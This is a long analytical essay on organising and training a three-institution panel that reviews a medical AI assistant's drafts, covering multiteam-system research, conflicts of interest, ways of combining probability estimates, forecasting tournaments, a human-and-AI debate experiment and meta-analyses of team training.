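*Mind the (identification) gap* followed an organisation for the first two years after it grouped its teams into multiteam systems. Employees identified more with their own team than with the system, especially in larger systems. The gap narrowed over time, mostly because people came to identify more with the system. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can gain a new loyalty without giving up the one they have. But the study covered only one organisation, where everyone had the same employer, and many panels last less than two years.

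Loyalties can also be uneven. In *Identity Asymmetries*, Mell, DeChurch and colleagues (2020) studied how teams exchange information when some teams identify mainly with themselves and others with the whole system. On the panel, the evaluator might share every report while the engineer clears each sentence with a manager first. The evaluator would probably notice after a while and become more careful about sharing too.

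Keiser searched the literature up to January 2020 and found only two experiments on training for multiteam systems. In one, *Leadership in Multiteam Systems* (DeChurch and Marks, 2006), 384 students flew simulated fighter missions in 64 six-person systems, each made up of a leadership team and two other teams. Some leadership teams learned an effective strategy, practised planning and received feedback. Some watched a scripted video of good coordination. Both kinds of training improved leadership and coordination between the teams, and systems with better leadership performed better.

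Another option is to give people experience of several functions. De Vries and colleagues studied 236 multi-team systems of 14 people each on a US Air Force leadership course. Their results support the idea that members with broad experience help teams coordinate but may avoid difficult specialist work. The benefit depended on a central team that stayed in close contact with the others and told them what the whole system needed. An engineer who has spent six months on a ward could therefore be very useful to the panel, provided that somebody keeps an overview and the engineer still investigates the hard faults in the model.

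The medical panel has no such central team. Keiser cites evidence that when teams in a multiteam system share leadership, the resulting failures of coordination can outweigh the benefits. Sharing it among all three institutions may seem fairer, but they could instead name one coordinator who tracks open questions and has no vote on the drafts.

### Different definitions of the same problem

Teams can coordinate badly because their members are unknowingly working on different problems. Cronin and Weingart (2007), in *Representational Gaps, Information Processing, and Conflict in Functionally Diverse Teams*, call such differences representational gaps. They argue that people with different functions are more likely to see the task differently, and come into conflict because they are trying to solve incompatible problems.

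When the assistant recommends too high a dose for a patient with weak kidneys, the engineer wants to fix the fault in how the model reads laboratory values, the physician wants this patient to get the right dose, and the evaluator wants to know how many other hospitals have the same fault. If the physician corrects the dose by hand and considers the matter closed, the engineer loses the example needed to find the fault and may think her careless. She may think the engineer cold for asking about file formats while a patient waits.

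The three reviewers have different ideas of what they are supposed to finish today. None of them has made an error or disputes a fact, and they may even agree on values, since all of them would like the patient treated, the model repaired and the other hospitals warned. A trainer can bring out these differences by asking each reviewer to complete the sentence "we are done with this draft when ..." before they discuss it.

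*Same Page, Different Books* (Firth, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) tested whether frame-of-reference training can reduce such gaps between teams. This was the other experiment that Keiser found. Almost 3,500 US Air Force officers, grouped into 249 multiteam systems of 14 people, took part in a simulation used to develop leaders. Each system had specialised teams and a leadership team.

Success depended a good deal on knowing where targets were and how certain that information was. Without a common standard, "high confidence" might mean a clear sighting to one team and a good guess to another. Leaders who took both reports at face value could send resources to the wrong place.

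In the experimental condition, the leadership team received three minutes of training. Keiser describes this as a handout and an explanation of the criteria for rating how certain a target's location was. The specialised teams did not get this information. Firth and colleagues expected the leaders to use these criteria when they dealt with the other teams, so that the whole system would understand its situation in the same way.

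Training improved coordination between teams, which in turn improved the system's performance. The benefit was greater when members also coordinated well within their own teams, though this depended on each team's function. Good organisation inside a team therefore seems to support work between teams, even though strong bonds inside a team can harm it. For example, the developer's engineers can have clear roles and reliable hand-offs without thinking less of the hospital.

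It is remarkable that three minutes of training had any measurable effect on 14 people when only some of them received it. Keiser notes that the effects on coordination were typically small. An experiment with fewer systems might well have missed them.

The reason the training worked is less clear. The handout explained how to judge something that mattered a great deal to success, so leaders may have made better decisions about targets, and those decisions may have made coordination easier. The experiment varied the training but not the coordination, so it can't separate this explanation from the one Firth and colleagues prefer. Researchers could separate the two by giving a comparison group an equally useful handout about something the teams don't have to communicate.

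The officers also had much more in common than the members of the medical panel do. They worked for one employer, knew the same ranks and procedures, and wanted the same mission to succeed. Each target had a real location, so a confidence rating could turn out right or wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a shared standard for one important judgement can help teams work together, but weak evidence that a handout could get a developer and a hospital to agree on what makes a draft acceptable.

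The easiest way to use the result would be to define a few phrases that the institutions use with each other, such as "known issue" or "clinically urgent". The panel's coordinator and one contact person in each institution would need the definitions most.

### What training cannot remove

Keiser recommends first asking whether a multiteam system's problems come from a lack of training, since changing the structure or replacing people in key roles may help more. Some problems on a panel drawn from three institutions clearly have other causes.

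A conflict of interest can remain however much reviewers are trained. If releasing a dangerous draft does 20 points of harm and holding a sound one does 1, a physician who cares only about the patient should hold a draft when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. But the panel's engineer has a manager who complains about every sound draft the panel holds, so the engineer counts holding one as 5 points of harm. This raises the engineer's threshold to 5 in 25, or 20%. If both reviewers correctly put the chance at 10%, the physician wants to hold the draft and the engineer wants to release it. Training them to estimate the chance more accurately would not settle the disagreement, because both estimates are already correct.

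This can happen even if the engineer is honest. People under such pressure often come to believe the risk really is lower, and then their estimates differ too.

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual rule, isn't enough. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped others estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even more inflated advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A better rule would forbid the developer from tying the engineer's pay, appraisal or bonus to release rates or launch dates. Reviewers with a personal stake in a particular draft, such as having built the feature that failed, should supply the facts and leave the vote to a substitute. Excluding everyone the developer pays would go too far, because the panel would lose the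 person who can read the logs.

Confidentiality causes a different problem, because it may prevent reviewers from sharing facts they want to share. The evaluator may know that two hospitals had the same error but have promised not to identify them or describe the cases. Before the first draft arrives, the institutions should agree in writing on the minimum that any reviewer may always say, such as "I have reports from elsewhere that make me doubt this dose". They should also name someone with permission to see the reports who can quickly confirm that they exist. The agreement also has to cover what reviewers may say in public. AI companies' existing terms on this differ considerably from one outside evaluator to the next.

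Each reviewer's access should depend on what they have to check. Whoever has to confirm that the model received the latest kidney value gets access to both the laboratory system and the log, limited to the case under review. Equal access for everyone would give the developer's engineer every patient's full record, which would violate the patients' privacy for little benefit. If an institution refuses a request for access, the refusal is recorded and the draft stays on hold until the reviewer gets the information or the senior doctor decides to go ahead without it. The senior doctor needs this option because a refusal could otherwise leave a patient waiting indefinitely.

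All three reviewers depend on their employers. The engineer may worry about a promotion, the physician works for a hospital that has paid for the assistant, and the evaluator's ministry may have promised the public that AI will shorten waiting times. A course on speaking up could harm a reviewer whose employer punishes people who do. Fixed-term appointments would help, as would a rule that no institution may withdraw its reviewer over a verdict. An institution that wants to replace someone early should have to give its reasons in writing to the other two.

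Managers can still retaliate in less visible ways against reviewers who delay a launch. Reviewers therefore need someone outside their own institution to whom they can report pressure, and who has the authority to suspend releases while investigating. The three institutions could also count how often reviewers leave the panel early. If the developer has replaced three engineers in a year, each soon after they blocked an important draft, the other two institutions should ask why before they train the fourth.

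## Turning separate judgements into one decision under uncertainty

The three reviewers can share every fact they have and still not know whether a dose is too high. Suppose the assistant recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, the laboratory can't repeat the kidney test until tomorrow, and the ward staff need an answer now. The engineer puts the chance that the dose is too high for this patient at 10%, the evaluator at 30%, and the physician at 45%, and somebody has to turn these estimates into one decision.

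### From three probabilities to one action

The panel has to estimate how likely harm is, combine the estimates, and choose an action. Keeping these steps separate helps because the first two concern the facts, while the choice of action also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose the three institutions have agreed that releasing a dangerous draft is four times as bad as holding a sound one. The ratio would be higher if waiting were harmless, but this patient could have a stroke overnight. If p is the probability that the dose is too high, releasing the draft has an expected cost of 4p, and holding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Holding is better when

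4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.20

The average of the three estimates is 0.28. With that average, the expected loss is 1.13 for releasing the draft and 0.72 for holding it, so the panel should hold it.

Now suppose the chair asks the panel to vote on whether the dose is more likely than not to be too high. All three estimates are below 50%, so the panel votes 3–0 that it isn't and releases the draft. The chair asked about the wrong threshold, though nobody misread the chart or made an arithmetic error. If the chair had asked whether to hold the draft, and each reviewer had compared their estimate with 20%, the vote would have been 2–1 for holding.

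Training should therefore teach reviewers that a draft may need to be held even if it is probably fine. A trainer could give them invented cases that state the probability of harm and how bad each error would be, so that they practise only choosing the action. The reviewers should also see how the decision depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If a missed harm were only twice as bad as a wrongful hold, the threshold would be 33%, and the same three estimates would favour release. Since this ratio is a value judgement, the institutions should set it before the draft arrives. Otherwise a reviewer who wants to release a draft may argue that the risk is low when they mean that the delay would do too much harm.

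Reviewers also need to estimate the probability of the same event. Most patients who get too high a dose don't have a serious bleed, so a reviewer who estimates the chance of a bleed will give a much lower number than one who estimates the chance of a wrong dose. The engineer's 10% and the physician's 45% might not conflict, because the engineer may have estimated the chance of a bleed and the physician the chance of a wrong dose.

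### Two averages and what they assume

The simplest way to combine the estimates is to take their mean, (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.45)/3 = 0.28. Another common formula is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9, 30% to 3/7 and 45% to 9/11. The panel multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root:

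(1/9 × 3/7 × 9/11)^(1/3) ≈ 0.34

It then converts the result back into a probability, 0.34/1.34 ≈ 0.25. Both averages are above 20%, so both formulas lead to the same decision here.

The formulas differ most when someone is nearly certain. If one reviewer estimates 0%, the odds are zero, and the geometric mean is zero whatever the other two estimate. A panel that uses the geometric mean should not accept estimates of 0% or 100%.

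Neither average can exceed the highest estimate. That limit is reasonable if the reviewers have all read the same evidence differently, but it can be badly wrong if each has seen different evidence. Suppose 5% of such drafts recommend too high a dose, and all three reviewers started from that figure. The engineer then learned something that raised the odds from 1/19 to 1/9, a factor of about 2.1. The evaluator's information raised them by a factor of 8.1 and the physician's by a factor of 15.5. If the three pieces of information are unrelated, the panel should multiply the starting odds by all three factors. This gives odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance that the dose is too high, compared with 28% and 25% from the averages.

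In practice, reviewers' evidence is rarely fully separate, and multiplying would count twice anything that two reviewers both know. It is safer for them to share what they know and then estimate again. This is another reason to draw out facts that only one reviewer knows, even when the panel has a formula for combining opinions.

Forecasting researchers sometimes correct for such overly moderate averages by making the combined forecast more extreme. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that their best formula did this and also gave some forecasters more weight than others. A hospital shouldn't copy such a correction blindly. Squaring the odds, a simple version of it, would lower the panel's 25% to 10% and lead the hospital to release the draft, even though each reviewer thinks the risk is higher than usual.

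### What 45 minutes of probability training achieved

The tournament that Mellers and colleagues describe is the best evidence that people can learn to estimate probabilities better. An American intelligence research agency paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The group from Pennsylvania and Berkeley ran an experiment in which its forecasters made forecasts on 199 questions over two years.

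The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% on a yes-or-no question gets 0.50.

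Forecasters get the best expected score, which here is the lowest, by reporting what they really believe. An engineer who believes a draft has a 30% chance of being dangerous can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 30%, but 0.50 by reporting 10% to get the draft released. A hospital that scores its reviewers this way gives them a small reason to resist pressure from their employers.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and to different ways of working. Probability training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Another course taught people to imagine a wider range of possible futures. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discussed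 the questions online in teams of up to 25.

These are the average Brier scores for forecasts in the middle two weeks of a question during that year:

| Way of working | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Training helped in every row, and working in a team helped more. Team members exchanged news articles and arguments, then each submitted their own forecast without having to agree on one. They had also had a lesson in explaining their forecasts and criticising one another constructively, which may account for part of the teams' advantage.

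Both benefits appeared again in the second year, but training added little for people already in teams. Trained and untrained teams both averaged 0.16 in the last week of a question, and the trained teams did slightly worse in the first week. The researchers also put the 60 best forecasters of the first year into five elite teams, which beat everyone else by a wide margin. Since no comparable forecasters stayed in ordinary teams, it's hard to tell how much of that lead came from grouping them together. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a later analysis of the same tournament, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy.

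Training improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. But a perfectly calibrated reviewer can still be useless. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are dangerous. A reviewer who gives every draft a 20% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.32. Another gives 80% to 20 drafts, 16 of which are dangerous, and 5% to the other 80, 4 of which are dangerous. This reviewer is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.14, by distinguishing dangerous drafts from sound ones. Forecasters call this ability resolution, and training improved it too.

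The forecasters were well calibrated overall, but least so when they claimed certainty. When they forecast 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. A trainer could look for the same overconfidence in reviewers who call a draft "definitely safe".

Even good forecasters sometimes do badly on a single question. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which evidently settled the question as a yes. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A hospital that judged its reviewers by one bad outcome could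 easily replace a better forecaster with a worse one.

Nobody in the tournament reviewed AI outputs, and every question eventually had an answer. Drafts with planted errors can give reviewers similar feedback, though the hospital will need many of them to measure calibration. If a reviewer gives each of 20 drafts a 30% chance of being dangerous and 6 turn out to be, the reviewer looks perfectly calibrated, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

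### Estimating, talking and estimating again

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines discussion with separate estimates. Each reviewer on the panel would first *investigate* the draft alone and write down the lowest and highest plausible probabilities of harm, along with a best estimate. A facilitator would then show everyone the estimates without names. The reviewers would *discuss* why their estimates differ, clear up misunderstandings and question each other's evidence. Each would then privately *estimate* again, and the facilitator would *aggregate* the second estimates by formula.

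For example, the engineer might hear about the patient's dehydration and go from 10% to 25%. The physician might learn that the model used a more recent kidney value than she had thought, and go from 45% to 40%. If the evaluator stays at 30%, the mean is now 32%. They still disagree, which the protocol allows. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues, groups keep the scores anonymous and don't seek consensus so that peer pressure won't distort individual judgements.

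*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six participants in eight random groups predicted quantities such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. For such quantities, people give a best estimate and a range, and state how sure they are that the range contains the true value. Earlier research had found that people are less overconfident when they choose this confidence level themselves. The researchers then stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level of 80%. If someone gives a best estimate of 50 and a range of 40 to 70, and is 60% sure of it, each side of the range grows by a factor of 80/60, which moves the ends to about 37 and 77.

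The pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, but realised during the discussion that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, the original answer alone would have added 6 to the mean, so the average would have been useless without the discussion.

In Wintle, Smith and colleagues' *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), 25 people in five groups judged whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. They spent roughly 15 minutes working alone on each finding and another 15 discussing it. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. In earlier studies that used simple surveys or betting markets, the figure ranged from 58% to 86%, but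 those studies covered different sets of findings, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is best.

Both tests show that people can do well with the protocol, and that second estimates tend to be better than first ones. But every group used the protocol, so the tests don't show that it works better than an ordinary meeting of the same length. Estimates also need to do more than fall on the right side of 50% to be useful to a panel whose threshold is 20%.

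The developers of the protocol have proposed it for work similar to joint review. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends it to journal editors who must turn several reviewers' opinions into one decision. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used it with 33 people from fields including computer science, philosophy and the military to identify issues involving AI, though that exercise had no right answers to check against. Hospitals can also choose other procedures. Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five for healthcare decisions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*.

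The panel would need to adapt the protocol for two reasons. In a group of three, a comment about log files identifies the engineer, so the protocol offers little anonymity. The protocol also shows people one another's estimates before they discuss the evidence, whereas groups in hidden-profile experiments did much better when they exchanged facts before preferences. The reviewers could first make private estimates, then share their facts, and only then see one another's estimates. This seems a sensible way to combine the two findings, but neither set of experiments tested it.

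### An experiment with AI debates and human judges

Few experiments compare ways of combining people's judgements of AI outputs. The most relevant is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). After exclusions, it included 507 people recruited online, who were not trained reviewers and had no special knowledge of the topics.

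Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government had banned them, and the false one was that it had supported exploratory research and given up. Most participants then answered again after reading a debate in which two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked.

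Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A comparison group questioned a single AI model that argued for one statement, a true one for some participants and a false one for others. Hearing only one side left their accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but raised their average confidence from 57 to 73.

Other participants read the debate, answered, and then discussed it in a chat room with one to three other people for 3 to 10 minutes. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and nobody had to agree. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though not significantly after correction for multiple tests, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Of the 127 people, 6 switched to the right answer during the discussion and 7 switched away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. Another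 group discussed the debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also found that accuracy under a majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Under confidence-weighted voting, which counts each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They conclude that voting produced the largest gains of the procedures with several judges.

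This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't come from a randomised comparison of voting with discussion. Nobody in the experiment voted. After collecting the data, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 hypothetical groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The voting figures are therefore shares of groups that were right, while the discussion figures are shares of individuals.

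The difference in units matters because a majority vote magnifies changes in accuracy around 50%. In the voting groups, 19.9% of individuals switched to the right answer after the debate and 6.9% switched away, a gain of 13 points. If individual accuracy rose from 45% to 58%, the majority of three independent judges would go from 42.5% right to 61.9% right. Majority voting alone would then turn a 13-point individual gain into a 19-point group gain, the same as the researchers found. The voting groups also started lower than the people who discussed the debate, and the two finished almost level, at 62.5% and 62.2%. For a fair test, the researchers would have to assign groups to vote or to discuss, then take one verdict from each group.

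Weighting by confidence also has only a tiny advantage, with 47 correct groups instead of 45. Confidence was still somewhat informative. Among people who had read the debate, those whose confidence was at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A panel that wants to use confidence should record it before the reviewers talk, since talking raised confidence without improving accuracy.

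The tournament suggests that discussion is still worthwhile for a hospital's reviewers. The two results probably differ because of what people had to discuss. The forecasters had months to find and share articles. Carro and colleagues' participants had all read the same debate, weren't allowed to look anything up, and had at most ten minutes, so they had little to tell one another. The engineer, physician and evaluator can each open a different record, so they have information to share.

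### Panels of language models

Carro and colleagues also ran panels made up only of language models, and these did include a test of forced consensus. In one version, the judges were three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed each copy to hold either a true or a false general belief, so every panel had a two-to-one majority for the true belief or the false one. After reading a debate, the copies discussed it for three rounds.

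When the copies had to agree, the share of correct panel decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief. These panels were right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% of the time after it. In some panels, the lone mistaken judge apparently talked the other two out of the right answer. About 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer when the panel had to agree, compared with 25% when it didn't, but this can't explain the loss because joining the majority doesn't change the panel's verdict.

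Discussion without forced consensus raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in varied panels of seven, drawn from five different models and given different personal backgrounds. In panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Judges in the varied panels changed their minds more often when they were in a mistaken minority (27.8%) than when they were in a correct one (11.1%). In the identical panels, judges in a correct minority changed their minds more often. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it isn't clear which helped, and they did not test voting with varied panels.

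These results are weak support for mixing professions in hospitals and never demanding agreement, though that may be good advice. The models held their false beliefs because they were instructed to, and they were also instructed to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that gave way may have been following one instruction rather than the other. Human reviewers believe things because of what they have seen, and they can go and check. They also have managers and reputations, which could make them either more stubborn than a model or quicker to give in. Three copies of one model share nearly all their weaknesses, whereas even three physicians from one ward have treated different patients. The human groups in the experiment never had to reach consensus, so there is no direct evidence here of what happens when people must.

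### What each rule does with a confident minority

Decision rules matter most when one reviewer is sure and the other two disagree. The table applies several rules to two such cases, with the same 20% threshold. In both cases, the physician is the reviewer who is sure.

| Rule | Physician 0.90, others 0.10 and 0.15 | Physician 0.02, others 0.30 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on whether to hold | Release | Hold |
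| Mean | Hold (0.38) | Hold (0.22) |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Hold (0.36) | Release (0.14) |
| Consensus | Depends on who gives way | Depends on who gives way |
| Physician decides | Hold | Release |
| Escalation | Senior doctor decides | Senior doctor decides |

Under a majority vote, the physician's 90% counts the same as 21% would. This protects the panel from a colleague who is always certain, but it discards the panel's best warning. Majority voting suits questions on which the reviewers have about equal knowledge and wrongly releasing an output is about as bad as wrongly holding it. Confidence-weighted voting lets one reviewer outvote two others only if that reviewer's confidence exceeds theirs combined.

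Averaging takes the strength of an opinion into account. The geometric mean of the odds is especially sensitive to estimates near certainty. If the physician went from 90% to 99% in the first case, the ordinary mean would rise only from 38% to 41%, but the probability given by the geometric mean of the odds would rise from 36% to 56%. A panel should use the geometric mean only if its members' extreme estimates have proved reliable. Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate. If the physician's true estimate is 30% and her colleagues say 10% and 15%, the mean is 18% and the panel releases the draft, but she can get it held by claiming 50%. Scoring everyone's estimates on planted drafts would discourage this, because members who exaggerate lose points in the long run.

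Consensus leaves the outcome to whoever is more stubborn or more senior. Among the Dutch board members, a lone supporter of the best candidate rarely prevailed. Hemming and colleagues criticise the bodies that assess climate change and endangered species for demanding consensus from expert groups while giving them little or no advice on how to reach it. The main argument for consensus is that people may carry out a decision more willingly if they have all accepted it. That seems a weak reason here, because ward staff act on the draft, not the reviewers. A panel can agree on the facts, the threshold and the procedure without having to agree on the probability.

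Having one designated person decide is fast and makes it clear who is responsible, but choosing the right person is difficult. Hemming and colleagues cite research showing that one person sometimes outperforms a group, but that years of experience and recommendations from colleagues rarely identify that person in advance. In their own study, they also found no clear link between participants' backgrounds and how well they estimated, but those participants came from broadly related fields. A physician is plainly a better choice than an engineer to settle a disagreement about a dose, but not one about what the model read.

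The panel can divide the question by expertise instead of choosing one person to answer all of it. The engineer estimates a 60% chance that the model used an outdated kidney value. The physician estimates a 40% chance that the dose is too high if the value is outdated and a 5% chance if it isn't. The combined probability that the dose is too high is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 26%, which is above the threshold. Neither had to guess about the other's field. This method works only if the panel has found the right questions, because the sum leaves out any danger that nobody thought of.

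A confident minority gets the most consideration under escalation, since one reviewer can get a second hearing for a concern that the other two reject. But escalation only passes the decision to the senior doctor, who still needs the three estimates, the reasons for them and the threshold, and who will soon stop paying attention if half the drafts arrive this way. The panel could escalate only when the disagreement would change the decision. Estimates of 30%, 45% and 80% are far apart, but all of them support holding the draft. With estimates of 10%, 15% and 90%, the reviewers disagree about whether to hold it, and a colleague being 90% sure of danger is reason enough for a phone call.

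For the medical panel, it is probably best to average the second private estimates, compare the result with a threshold set in advance, and let any reviewer escalate a serious objection. None of the studies tested this combination, but a hospital that keeps the private estimates for its planted drafts can later calculate what decisions voting, each kind of average and each possible decider would have produced, much as Carro and colleagues did with their voting groups. It can't do this for consensus, because nobody knows who would have given in.

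## What trials of team training show, and how to test it with AI reviewers

Hospitals usually buy a training course that combines a talk about communication, a few simulated cases and a debrief, and they want to know whether people work better afterwards. Researchers have tested many such courses on flight crews, medical teams, soldiers and students, and several meta-analyses combine the results.

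### The average benefit and how much it varies

*The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 72 interventions in 51 articles, with 8,439 participants. Every study compared teams that received teamwork training with teams that didn't. McEwan and colleagues left out courses that also taught technical skills, since such a course could improve a surgical team's performance by making its members better surgeons. Their search ended in September 2015, so none of these teams reviewed output from modern language models.

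They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between trained and untrained teams in standard deviations. I² is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance.

| Outcome | Interventions | d (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 39 | 0.68 (0.43 to 0.94) | 94% |
| Teamwork, without outliers | 37 | 0.55 (0.39 to 0.71) | 81% |
| Team performance | 50 | 0.92 (0.65 to 1.19) | 94% |
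| Team performance, without outliers | 45 | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.69) | 57% |

The lower figures are more believable. One of the outlying studies reported performance gains of 4.6 and 6.0 standard deviations, which would mean that nearly every trained team beat nearly every untrained one.

If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.58 means that about 72% of trained teams do better than the average untrained team, and that a randomly chosen trained team does better than a randomly chosen untrained team about 66% of the time. Suppose untrained review panels catch 45% of dangerous drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between panels. The same effect would raise the average to about 54%. That improvement is worth having, but trained panels would still miss almost half of the dangerous drafts.

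Effects also vary considerably around the average. A rough calculation from the published results, excluding outliers, suggests that the true effect of a new course would usually be between 0 and 1.1 on performance and between −0.3 and 1.4 on teamwork. A hospital can therefore expect some benefit from a typical course but may still buy one that has no effect.

These ranges may be too wide, because the meta-analysis seems to have counted people where it should have counted teams. For example, the radar experiment by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues had 40 teams of three. McEwan and colleagues list its result with a standard error of 0.19, which is about right for 120 independent people, but 40 teams would give 0.32. Overstating each study's precision makes chance differences between studies look real. If every performance study had used teams of three and been miscounted this way, correcting the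 error would remove all the measured heterogeneity. Team sizes varied, so the true heterogeneity is probably between zero and the measured amount.

It is harder to judge how biased the studies are, because McEwan and colleagues tested for publication bias but did not rate the quality of each study. They calculated that it would take 6,692 unpublished studies with no effect to bring the performance result down to zero. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that missing studies would average exactly zero, when some might have found harm. Their search for dissertations is a better safeguard, since researchers have to finish those even when the results are dull.

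Salas, DiazGranados and colleagues (2008) had already concluded in *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* that team training improves team performance. Their analysis included courses that mixed teamwork with technical skills, and it combined studies with and without control groups, so it is weaker evidence of the effect of teamwork training alone.

### Lectures, practice and the choice of skills

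Most buyers of team training have to choose between a lecture and something more active. McEwan and colleagues compared four methods, including team reviews, which are briefings and debriefs held during a team's normal work.

| Method | Effect on teamwork | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Workshops | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Simulation | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Team reviews | 0.64 | 0.69 |

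They conclude that lecturing people about teamwork is not enough. That is probably right, but their data support it only weakly. Only four interventions in each column were lectures, the four methods did not differ significantly on either outcome, and lectures did significantly improve performance. The experiments on rater training give a stronger reason to prefer practice, because they varied the components of a course directly and also found that practice with feedback improved accuracy more than explanation did.

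The number of skills seemed to matter more. McEwan and colleagues sorted teamwork into preparing for the task, coordinating during it, reviewing it afterwards, and managing personal relations. Courses on only one of these hardly changed teamwork (0.05, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.35), while courses on two or more had effects between 0.57 and 0.98. But one-skill courses had an effect of 0.61 on performance, about as much as the broader ones. They probably appeared to improve results without improving teamwork because different studies measured the two outcomes, with different tasks and teams, and nobody randomly assigned the number of skills. A hospital that wants to improve hand-offs could sensibly add a short, inexpensive debrief about them, but it needn't buy a course that covers everything.

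New teams improved their teamwork more than existing ones did (0.67 against 0.33), perhaps because they had fewer habits to change. The article reports a p-value of 0.004 for this difference, but its test statistic of 4.04 corresponds to about 0.044, so the evidence is much weaker than reported.

For performance, the order was reversed, with existing teams improving by 0.99 and new ones by 0.54. McEwan and colleagues suggest that established teams may be better at turning what they learn into results. But after removing outliers, the researchers had only six interventions with existing teams. *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams*, the earlier meta-analysis of existing teams, found only a small to moderate benefit. The safest conclusion is that both kinds of team can gain, and that a hospital shouldn't disband a working panel or keep a bad one together because of these figures.

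The benefit also appears in measures other than the participants' own reports. Outside observers saw a larger improvement in teamwork (0.80) than the participants reported (0.38), and objective measures of performance improved by 0.61. Observers can be biased if they know who took the course, but that knowledge can't affect objective measures such as timings or error counts.

There is much less evidence about how much of the benefit remains after some months. McEwan and colleagues compared scores before and after training and left out later measurements, which few studies had taken. Among the trials described earlier, the police pairs showed no benefit two to six months after their course, and the benefit for the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers did not seem to last. We therefore can't assume that an effect of 0.58 on the day of the course will last for months.

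### From satisfied participants to patients

Training researchers often evaluate courses at four levels that Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in the 1950s: whether participants liked the course (reactions), whether they know or can do more (learning), whether they behave differently at work (transfer), and whether the organisation gets better outcomes (results). On the panel, a reviewer might enjoy the training day, learn to name the recipient of a warning, later do so on a busy Friday, and so prevent an overdose.

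*Saving Lives*, a meta-analysis of team training in health care (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016), found improvements at all four levels, with effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.89. The data also fit a sequence in which training improves learning, learning improves transfer, and transfer improves results. That sequence is plausible, but the fit doesn't prove it, because staff on a well-run ward may both learn more and have healthier patients.

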